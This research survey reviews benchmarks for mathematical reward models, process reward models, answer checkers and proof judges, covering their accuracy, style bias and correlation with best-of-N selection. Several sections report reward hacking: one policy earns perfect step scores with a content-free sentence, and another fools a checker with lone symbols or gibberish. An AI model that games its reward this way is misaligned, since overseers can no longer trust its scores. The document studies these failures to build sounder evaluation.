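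ArmoRM was right on 98.7% of pairs in RewardBench. At that accuracy, it should find the correct solution among ten 89% of the time if its errors are independent, or 88% in the worst case, where no two errors fall on the same problem. It scored 20.5% on RewardMATH, so at least 68 points of its 78-point drop cannot come from adding more wrong solutions of the kind in RewardBench. InternLM2-7B scored 37.3%, when it should have scored 62% with independent errors or 54% in the worst case. For this model, the additional wrong solutions could explain up to 41 points of the 58-point drop.

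The intermediate test more directly separates the change in solutions from the change in their number. The nine models' average accuracy fell 24 points when the solutions changed but the number stayed at two, and another 43 when the number rose to ten. The second drop is larger partly because chance accuracy fell from 50% to 10%. Corrected for chance, the averages are 0.73, 0.24 and 0.10, so more than three-quarters of the loss came with the new solutions.

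The new solutions might have been harder to judge for a reason other than style, perhaps because the varied models made subtler mistakes than the early GPT-4. Kim and colleagues also changed the correct and the wrong solutions separately, which makes it possible to check this.

| Reward model | Both as in RewardBench | Only correct solution rewritten | Only wrong solution from varied models | Both changed |
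|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 20.2 | 79.5 | 50.6 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 27.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.5 | 88.9 |

Rewriting the correct solution lowered Oasst's score by 75 points, although the mathematics was the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that Oasst favours short answers. The same change raised GRM-Gemma-2B's score by 32 points, so RewardBench's style cue had been lowering its score.

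The rewriting had little effect on Skywork-Reward's accuracy, but it fell by about 30 points when the wrong solutions came from other models. Two process reward models that are strong at mathematics improved with the same change. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gained more than 20 points, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B rose from 80% to 86%. Subtler mistakes alone would not explain Skywork-Reward's drop, because they should have lowered these models' accuracy too. Most likely, Skywork-Reward had been detecting the early GPT-4's writing style rather than its errors. The boxed answers that reWordBench swapped were another cue in the same items.

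In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that Skywork-o1-Open-PRM might score low on RewardBench because human solutions leave out reasoning steps. But in these results, rewriting the human solutions step by step left its score at 80%.

### Selecting from up to 1,024 solutions

Benchmark scores matter to developers mainly as predictions of how a reward model will perform when used to select a policy's answers or train the policy. In the original study, Kim and colleagues tested proxy reward models against a gold one. With proxies trained on less data, the gold reward peaked sooner and then fell as optimisation continued. Among existing reward models, optimising against Oasst quickly led to over-optimisation, despite its high RewardBench score.

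The 2025 study turned this into a number for each of 14 reward models, nine discriminative and five process models. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each MATH500 problem, and the reward model picked the best of increasingly large samples. For best-of-N selection, the divergence from the original policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 5.93 for N = 1,024. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $x(\alpha - \beta x)$, where $x = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, to the quality of the selected solutions. If $f$ is the curve for an ideal selector that always knows which solutions are correct, and $g$ the curve for the reward model, their "degree of over-optimisation" is

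$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ marks the end of the range they tested. A value of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the ideal selector. A value near 1 means that selection gains almost nothing. With the policy MetaMath-Mistral-7B, $\gamma$ was 0.99 for Oasst, 0.60 for InternLM2-7B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The measure covers the whole shortfall, so it does not distinguish a reward model that actively misleads from one that is merely uninformative.

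Scores under RewardMATH's design tracked $\gamma$ closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.94 for this policy and 0.80 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. For RewardBench's mathematics items, $r^2$ was 0.03 and 0.01. Using one rewritten correct solution and one wrong solution from a varied group of models gave 0.82 and 0.60, so most of the improvement did not require ten solutions.

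Fourteen models are a small sample, and RewardBench's result depends heavily on which ones are included. In the published scores for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, leaving out the five process models raises RewardBench's $r^2$ from 0.03 to 0.34, and leaving out Oasst as well raises it to 0.73. RewardMATH's $r^2$ stays above 0.9 in both cases. So RewardBench was somewhat informative about ordinary discriminative models, but it failed badly on process models and on Oasst, which strongly favors short answers. A developer choosing between reward models cannot tell in advance which ones are exceptions.

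RewardMATH and $\gamma$ both use MATH500, so the same problems also appear on both sides of this comparison. Kim and colleagues report best-of-64 results on another 390 problems, from the Chinese college entrance exam. On these, the $r^2$ with the accuracy of the selected solutions is 0.83 for RewardMATH (compared with 0.94 on MATH500) and 0.05 for RewardBench. InternLM2-7B and Oasst had almost identical RewardBench scores, but MetaMath-Mistral-7B solved 20.8% of the exam problems when InternLM2-7B chose its answers and 8.2% when Oasst did.

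The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B against ten of the reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of MATH500, a range of only 21 problems, so chance could easily have changed their order. RewardMATH's $r^2$ with these results is about 0.67. A score averaged over many separate pairs tracked the PPO results better than one that requires the correct solution to rank first, perhaps because PPO also responds to the size of the rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark purely to match $\gamma$.

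Results outside mathematics give some support for comparing many answers. The Fudan NLP Lab reported at a 2025 conference that the best-of-N part of its benchmark, RMB, generally tracked the quality of trained language models better than the pairwise part. In code, Kim and colleagues compared three correct programs with three faulty ones for each task. Nine reward models' scores on this test followed best-of-16 results more closely than their RewardBench scores did. The same approach gave no significant $r^2$ in safety.

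### AceMath's benchmark: can a reward model beat a vote?

RewardMATH always includes one correct solution and nine wrong ones, whereas a real policy may produce several correct solutions or none. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA used a test that is closer to actual use. They took seven collections of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and had eight language models write eight solutions each to every problem. They drew eight of these 64 solutions at random, had the reward model choose one, and checked that solution's answer. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results.

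The test's two reference points are majority voting, which needs no reward model and takes the answer that most of the eight solutions agree on, and a perfect selector, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one.

| Selector | RewardMATH | AceMath's benchmark, average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 57.8 | 67.4 |
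| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 51.3 | 66.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 37.3 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 20.1 | 62.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 34.0 | 61.3 |
| Majority voting | – | 65.0 |
| Perfect selector | – | 77.2 |

The general-purpose reward models did worse than majority voting. Only the models built for mathematics improved on it, and the best of them closed 37% of the gap between voting and perfect selection.

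The same models are strong on both RewardMATH and AceMath's benchmark, but the weaker ones rank in a different order. InternLM2-7B scored 17 points higher than Skywork-Reward on RewardMATH, yet their averages on AceMath's benchmark are almost the same. InternLM2-7B led by 5 points on the MATH500 portion of AceMath's benchmark, but Skywork-Reward made up the difference elsewhere, mainly on university-level science and mathematics questions. RewardMATH scores may therefore predict performance on other kinds of problem less well than the high correlations suggest.

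AceMath's own models may have had an advantage. Their training data included solutions from at least four of the eight language models whose solutions appear in the benchmark, so they had been trained on examples of those models' style and typical mistakes. On RewardMATH, AceMath-72B-RM leads Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B by just two problems.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

Reward models have since improved on the low RewardMATH scores of October 2024. AceMath-72B-RM nearly doubled InternLM2-7B's 37.3% before the end of that year, and in 2025 Kim and colleagues measured 59.4% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Specialised training in mathematics seems to matter a great deal, so a model may judge solutions well largely because it can solve the problems itself.

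Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, tested this link without training a reward model. As the reward for a solution, they used the average probability that an ordinary language model assigned to the tokens of the final answer, given the preceding reasoning. Across eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, accuracy at solving MATH problems correlated at 0.83 with the RewardMATH scores obtained this way.

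With only eight models, the usual 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97, and models from the same family are not independent cases. The measure itself also produces part of the correlation, because a model that can solve a problem will tend to assign a high probability to the right answer, whether or not it notices errors in someone else's reasoning. Since MATH500's answers are public, a model that had memorised some of them would also look better at both tasks.

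The scoring method mattered at least as much as the model's size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 27.1% on RewardMATH when Du and colleagues used its confidence, 16.6% when they asked it whether each solution was correct, and 13.3% when it rated solutions out of five. A conventional discriminative reward model they trained from the same starting point scored 6.8%, below chance. When they used confidence, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 40.2%, slightly more than the 72-billion version's 38.5%.

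A model can also get better at judging solutions without getting better at solving problems. Du and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own solutions, choosing pairs in which its confidence in the correct and the incorrect answer differed most. The first round raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 71.2% to 75.0% and its RewardMATH score from 27.1% to 36.0%. After the second round, its MATH500 accuracy fell back to 71.4%, but its RewardMATH score rose again to 38.7%. Du and colleagues present this as better than every trained reward model in their comparison, which leaves out AceMath-7B-RM, a model with about the same number of parameters that scores 57.8%.

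RewardMATH is becoming dated. Many of its wrong solutions come from 2023 and 2024 models that made crude mistakes, and newer policies probably make errors that are harder to spot. When a problem has a known answer, developers of reasoning models now often check the policy's final answer against it during training, so they do not need a reward model.

That shortcut does not work for proofs, which may have no final answer to compare and can fail because of one invalid step. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are developing models that judge complete proofs written in ordinary language. They report that varied, trustworthy examples of proofs with verdicts are scarce, so they use language models to help produce the training data and have people audit it.

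## Grading mathematics step by step: process reward models under test

A solution to a competition problem can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, perhaps because two errors cancel out. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. A grader that checks only the final answer will accept all of these flawed solutions, whereas a process reward model should mark them down because it scores every step.

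### From step scores to one score

The score of each step depends on the problem and all the steps up to that point. Common ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into a single number are to take the last score $r_n$, the minimum, or the product.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the suitable rule for combining step scores depends on how developers labelled the training data. In *Monte Carlo estimation*, a language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label reflects how many continuations reach the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels predicts whether the solution will end well, so its last score already takes the whole solution into account. Human annotators and language-model judges instead label whether each step is itself correct. With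 these labels, one wrong step invalidates the solution, so the minimum or the product of the scores is more suitable.

The rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Last score | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.31 |

A ranks higher on the last score, though it might contain an error in step 2 that step 3 corrects. B has no weak step, so it ranks higher on both the minimum and the product.

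The rules also treat length differently. Adding a step never raises the minimum, and it lowers the product unless the step scores 1. Five steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.77, and ten have a product of 0.60. A policy trained against either rule can therefore gain by making fewer claims.

For some models, the choice of rule matters less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that in more than 40% of solutions, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and three other process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. These models therefore behaved partly like outcome reward models.

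### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. A model succeeds on an item if it identifies the earliest wrong step or, when there is none, marks all steps as correct. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions under this rule.

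The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and accuracy on fully correct ones, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, penalises models that accept nearly everything. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the faulty ones. The two figures average 49.5%, but the F1 score is 7.7%.

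For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error into correct solutions, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or circular reasoning. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories, one of which contains only correct alternative solutions. A model has to judge every step, and its score combines an F1 for the wrong steps with an F1 for the right ones. Random guessing scores about 50. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found over 92% of the modifications correct.

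| Model | ProcessBench, average F1 | ProcessBench, errors located when the final answer is right | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 27.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 53.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 61.9 | – | 66.8 |
| o1-mini, as a judge | 87.9 | – | 68.8 |
| People | – | – | 83.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leads Skywork by 31 points on ProcessBench but by less than one on PRMBench. The lead is smaller on PRMBench partly because that benchmark counts a redundant step as an error even if it is true, and a model that has learned to detect incorrect steps is unlikely to flag unnecessary ones. Qwen scored higher than Skywork on average across the four categories that PRMBench groups under soundness, such as false statements and contradictions between steps (71.0 to 68.5), but lower on redundancy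 and circular reasoning (52.1 to 59.6).

ProcessBench may also overstate the performance of Qwen's reward models. The same team built the benchmark and the models, and nearly a quarter of the benchmark's solutions come from the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose solutions were also used to train the reward models. Skywork was at a disadvantage because its scores need a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong, and Zheng and colleagues chose the one that worked best on grade-school problems. That choice could account for some of the drop in its F1 from 70.8 on those problems to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Still, a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model again had the best overall ProcessBench result among the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

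Many process reward models are too lenient. On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem, and found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and the accuracy of the chosen solutions (a rank correlation of −0.05). That result is weak evidence against the benchmark, because the seven models' selections differed in accuracy by only 2.4 points. They also scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, even for models where the last step's score is the better choice.

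### Edits that should and should not change the score

Neither benchmark measures how a model's score changes when a solution is edited. The 2025 paper *Reward Under Attack* tested this by applying eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench items, and named the extended benchmark PRM-BiasBench. Rewording solutions or changing their length had little effect on process reward models' scores, but a substantial share of solutions with corrupted logic also kept a high or unchanged score.

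In *Reward Under Attack*, a later paper with the same title and benchmark, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give detailed results for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used the last score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum score for Qwen, which looks for the first error. GPT-4o made the edits and checked them, and people reviewed cases where the score moved by more than 0.5.

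Four of the edits keep the meaning. They rephrase a step, make it wordier, make it shorter, or reorder the statements within it. The other four break the link between the problem and the reasoning:

- *Swapped question:* a solution about Jeff's walk to work now follows a question about the length of a rope.
- *Changed numbers:* the question puts Jeff's work 8 miles away, but the solution still uses the original 3.
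- *False assumption:* a step gains an unjustified claim, for example that two numbers are both greater than 20.
- *Removed question:* the model sees only the solution.

The table gives the mean change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | | |
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
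| Wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Shorter | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| **Logic broken** | | |
| Swapped question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Removed question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The small shifts in the upper half do not conflict with the 12-point loss that paraphrasing caused in reWordBench, which did not paraphrase mathematics. In addition, reWordBench measures accuracy on pairs of answers, while PRM-BiasBench tracks the score of a single solution.

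In the lower half, Qwen reacted strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions. Its average for false assumptions combines many scores that fell by almost 1 with others that hardly moved. If every score had either fallen by exactly 1 or stayed the same, a mean of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their full score.

The results for swapped questions are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, with shifts clustering around −0.8, while Qwen largely missed it. But in the summary statistics above, Skywork's average shift is smaller than Qwen's. The study therefore does not show which model is better at detecting that a solution answers a different question, though Qwen often misses this in both the text and the statistics.

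A small shift in score can be appropriate. If a solution gains a false assumption but never uses it, the final answer is still right, so a model like Skywork that predicts success need not lower its score much. Some of the difference between Qwen and Skywork may also come from their scoring rules rather than the models. One bad step lowers the minimum score wherever it occurs, but it lowers the last score only if its effect persists to the end. When the question is removed, the right score is unclear.

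### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

A model that scored every solution 0.9 would pass the rewording test perfectly and fail every test of logic, because no edit would change its score.

Real models are not that crude, but one that scores how much a text resembles careful mathematics would give similar results. Its scores would stay about the same when GPT-4o rephrases the steps, because the new steps are as fluent as the originals, and when the question is swapped, because the solution's text does not change.

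A model that really checks steps can also fail if it checks them only locally, because a step like "3 + 3 = 6" is true whatever the question. When the question's numbers are changed, the first step has 3 miles where the question has 8, and a model looking for wrong steps can find that contradiction. A solution about Jeff's walk is irrelevant to a question about ropes but doesn't contradict it. This may be why changing the numbers lowered Qwen's scores so much more than swapping the questions did.

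Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen, whose scores fell by an average of 0.85 and 0.78 on two of the four corruptions. It detects some errors, but not dependably.

### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, either the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to the abstract, the policy earned rewards above 0.9 with true accuracy below 4%.

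Only the Qwen run reached that level of reward. Its score rose to 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so its minimum score is perfect, and adding any mathematics could only have lowered it.

With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the exam's 30 problems. This policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out what the reward model liked about them, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the policy before training. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

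$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it did not reflect correct solutions either, since accuracy had barely moved.

Rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, but by 0.17 on solutions from a policy trained against a Skywork model. The comparison is not exact because the models differ in size (7 billion parameters in the editing test, 1.5 billion in training). But it fits the idea that training exposes stylistic preferences in the reward model that hardly show in ordinary text. The smaller model was also the easiest of the three to fool when Tiwari and colleagues searched for inputs that inflate the scores of flawed solutions.

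The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely solves an AIME problem, so even a perfect reward model would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. The high scores that both reward models gave to worthless answers are stronger evidence. A fairer test of whether they can improve a policy's mathematics would use problems that the policy sometimes gets right.

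### Do more accurate answer checkers hold up better?

A check of the final answer would have given the empty sentence no credit, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with such checks. But answer checkers also have weaknesses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that apply fixed rules with language models that judge whether two answers are equivalent.

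The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected some right ones. One marked 45° as wrong because the reference answer was π/4. On solutions from a strong reasoning model, the simplest of three programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of four datasets. A language model can recognize many of these as correct, so Huang and colleagues built hybrids in which it reviews only the answers the program rejects.

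They measured each language model's precision and recall on these rejected answers. *Precision* is the share of the answers the model accepted that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct answers that it accepted. They then used the hybrids as the reward for training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on the DeepScaleR dataset.

| Checker added to the program | Precision | Recall | Policy's average on six tests | Policy on AIME 2024 | Exploited in training? |
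|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 15.3 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | 20.4 | No |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 17.8 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 18.4 | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | – | 21.7 | No |

R1-Distill-Verifier is the same DeepSeek model after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it to check answers. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on the test but worse as a source of reward in training. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to get the checker's approval by outputting a lone symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Rewards rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best point in the run, before the collapse. The checker also failed on a second mathematics dataset and on a dataset of general science questions.

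Test accuracy did not predict the order of the results. The two most accurate checkers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B-Ia, both held up, and general-verifier also beat the program alone on the other two datasets. The least accurate checker produced the highest average in the table, though its 0.3-point lead over general-verifier is too small to mean much.

Huang and colleagues also tested each checker on 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answer. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted almost none of them. This test did not fully predict the training results either. The original DeepSeek model accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, not far below the fine-tuned version's 30%, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might.

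The benefit of a language-model checker also depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong checker matters most when the training data contain answers that are hard to verify, and less when most answers are plain numbers.

### Judging whole proofs

Answer checkers are of little use for proofs. Yang and colleagues tested their proof judge on 238 human-labelled proofs. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 76.8% of the time, against 71.6% for the model they started from. They then had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the proofs in three styles while keeping the logical structure.

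| Proof style | Starting model | Drop from original | ProofVerifier-8B | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6 | – | 76.8 | – |
| Mathematics forum | 56.7 | 14.9 | 58.2 | 18.6 |
| Textbook | 65.2 | 6.4 | 68.5 | 8.3 |
| Research article | 65.0 | 6.6 | 67.5 | 9.3 |

Yang and colleagues call the judge robust because it beats its starting model in every style. It is not robust if the standard is the drop under perturbation, which was between 8 and 19 points. Its score also fell more than the starting model's in each style, so part of what it learned seems to depend on how proofs in the original test look. A judge that accepted all 238 proofs would score 59%, since 141 are correct, and ProofVerifier-8B does no better than that on forum-style proofs.

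Some of the drop on forum proofs may be justified. Forum proofs are terse and leave a lot to the reader, so a complete proof may have gained real gaps when it was rewritten in that style, while its label stayed the same.

The judge is also lenient. On the original test it caught about 57% of the faulty proofs, which implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones. OPC-R1-8B, a competing judge trained on a different collection, scored 82.0% on that collection's test but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' proofs, below the untrained model that both judges started from. ProofVerifier-8B's scores on the same two tests were much closer, at 75.7% and 76.8%.

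In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of prompt significantly affected how well a language model judged proofs. Reinforcement learning made models less sensitive to the prompt and better at judging proofs, but no more precise on problems with a final answer. Mahdavi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often reward correct style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

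Formal proofs, written in a language that a computer can check, avoid the problem of uncertain labels. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains 250 pairs, each made up of a correct formal proof and a version with one of five kinds of deliberate error. General skill at reward modelling carried over to these pairs better than specialised training did. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses formal proofs to label ordinary written ones. A written proof counts as correct only if its counterpart in the formal language Lean passes the computer's check and a reviewing model confirms that the two match.

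*LeanPRM*'s training method also addresses leniency. When a proof contains both correct and incorrect steps, the reward for the step labels is the share of correct steps that the judge accepts, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it flags. A judge that accepts all the correct steps but flags only one of two incorrect ones gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a judge that accepts every step gets zero.

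## RM-Bench: style against substance, and an audit with perturbed inputs

Boxed answers, short solutions and fluent steps have all misled reward models in mathematics, and researchers found each of these cues by working out why particular models failed. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead builds style into the test. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles, so the results show how often a reward model scores the right answer higher when the wrong one has the more appealing style.

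### Three styles of each answer

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts in four domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factually correct answer | An answer with a planted factual error |
| Code | 228 | A program that passes its tests | Another program that fails them |
| Mathematics | 529 | A solution with the right result | Another solution with a wrong result |
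| Safety, harmless prompts with alarming words | 157 | A helpful answer | A needless refusal |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | A refusal | A harmful answer |

GPT-4o wrote almost all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model cannot do well just by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. The exceptions are the harmful answers, which come from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. The chat pairs differ by a small error, and people checked that the chosen answer was correct and that the rejected one contained the mistake. The right and wrong programs and mathematical solutions are separate attempts, so they may differ in more than the mistake, and the answers in the safety pairs differ completely. The paper gives 183 chat prompts in its text but 129 in its statistics. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, also lists 129.

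One prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct short answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so its confidence in the correct answer was 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's, and lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer to 0.46.

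By default, GPT-4o writes detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. To get the other two styles, Liu, Yao and colleagues had it remove the Markdown and then summarise the plain version. With three styles of each answer, each prompt has nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
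|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy when the chosen answer has style $i$ and the rejected answer has style $j$, numbered from the plainest to the most elaborate, then

$$\text{hard} = \frac{A_{12} + A_{13} + A_{23}}{3}$$

and the other two levels are averages of the same kind. The overall score is the average of all nine cells. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to train style bias out of reward models, explains that the official scoring gives the four domains equal weight. One chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as one mathematics prompt.

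A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and chose at random when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard comparisons. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as if it had chosen at random every time. The two models would differ in the gap between easy and hard accuracy, which would be 100 points for the first and zero for the second.

Answers matched in style can still differ in length. In chat, the detailed rejected answers average 406 tokens and the detailed chosen ones 351, so a preference for length also lowers a model's score on the normal comparisons. In mathematics, the lengths are almost identical.

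### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table shows six of the twenty with the highest overall scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
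| InternLM2-7B-reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 40.3 | 67.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | 64.8 |

The paper stresses that the best model's hard accuracy, 46.6%, is below the 50% expected from guessing. When the styles matched, the same model ranked the better answer higher in 74.7% of pairs, so it was not simply guessing, but a more elaborate style in the worse answer could reverse the ranking. Its hard accuracy was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%).

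SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the twenty models, but it did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones. It seems to prefer short, plain answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. High hard accuracy is therefore not good evidence that a model is unaffected by style unless its easy accuracy is about as high.

Averaged over the three levels, the twenty models scored between 79% and 96% in safety, where the two answers are completely different. They scored between 51% and 71% in mathematics and between 50% and 59% in code. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and wordiness separately, which might reduce style bias, but its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

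The training method also made a difference. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same preference data, one discriminative and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO model was 2 to 5 points more accurate on all four datasets. But when they scored answers without comparing each answer's probability with its probability before training, the DPO models did worse than the discriminative ones. The comparison may help because it cancels out much of the probability that a language model gives to any text in a familiar style.

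Scores have since risen a great deal. In the *Skill-RM* (2026) comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained on 26 million curated pairs, has the highest RM-Bench score, 92.8. The paper's new method, a generative judge, scores 91.5 when built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but only 84.2 with a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The overall score also limits how much style bias can remain. With an average of 92.8%, the Skywork model must have a hard accuracy of at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4%, which assumes it got every easy and normal pair right. That minimum is 32 points above the hard accuracy of the leading model of 2024.

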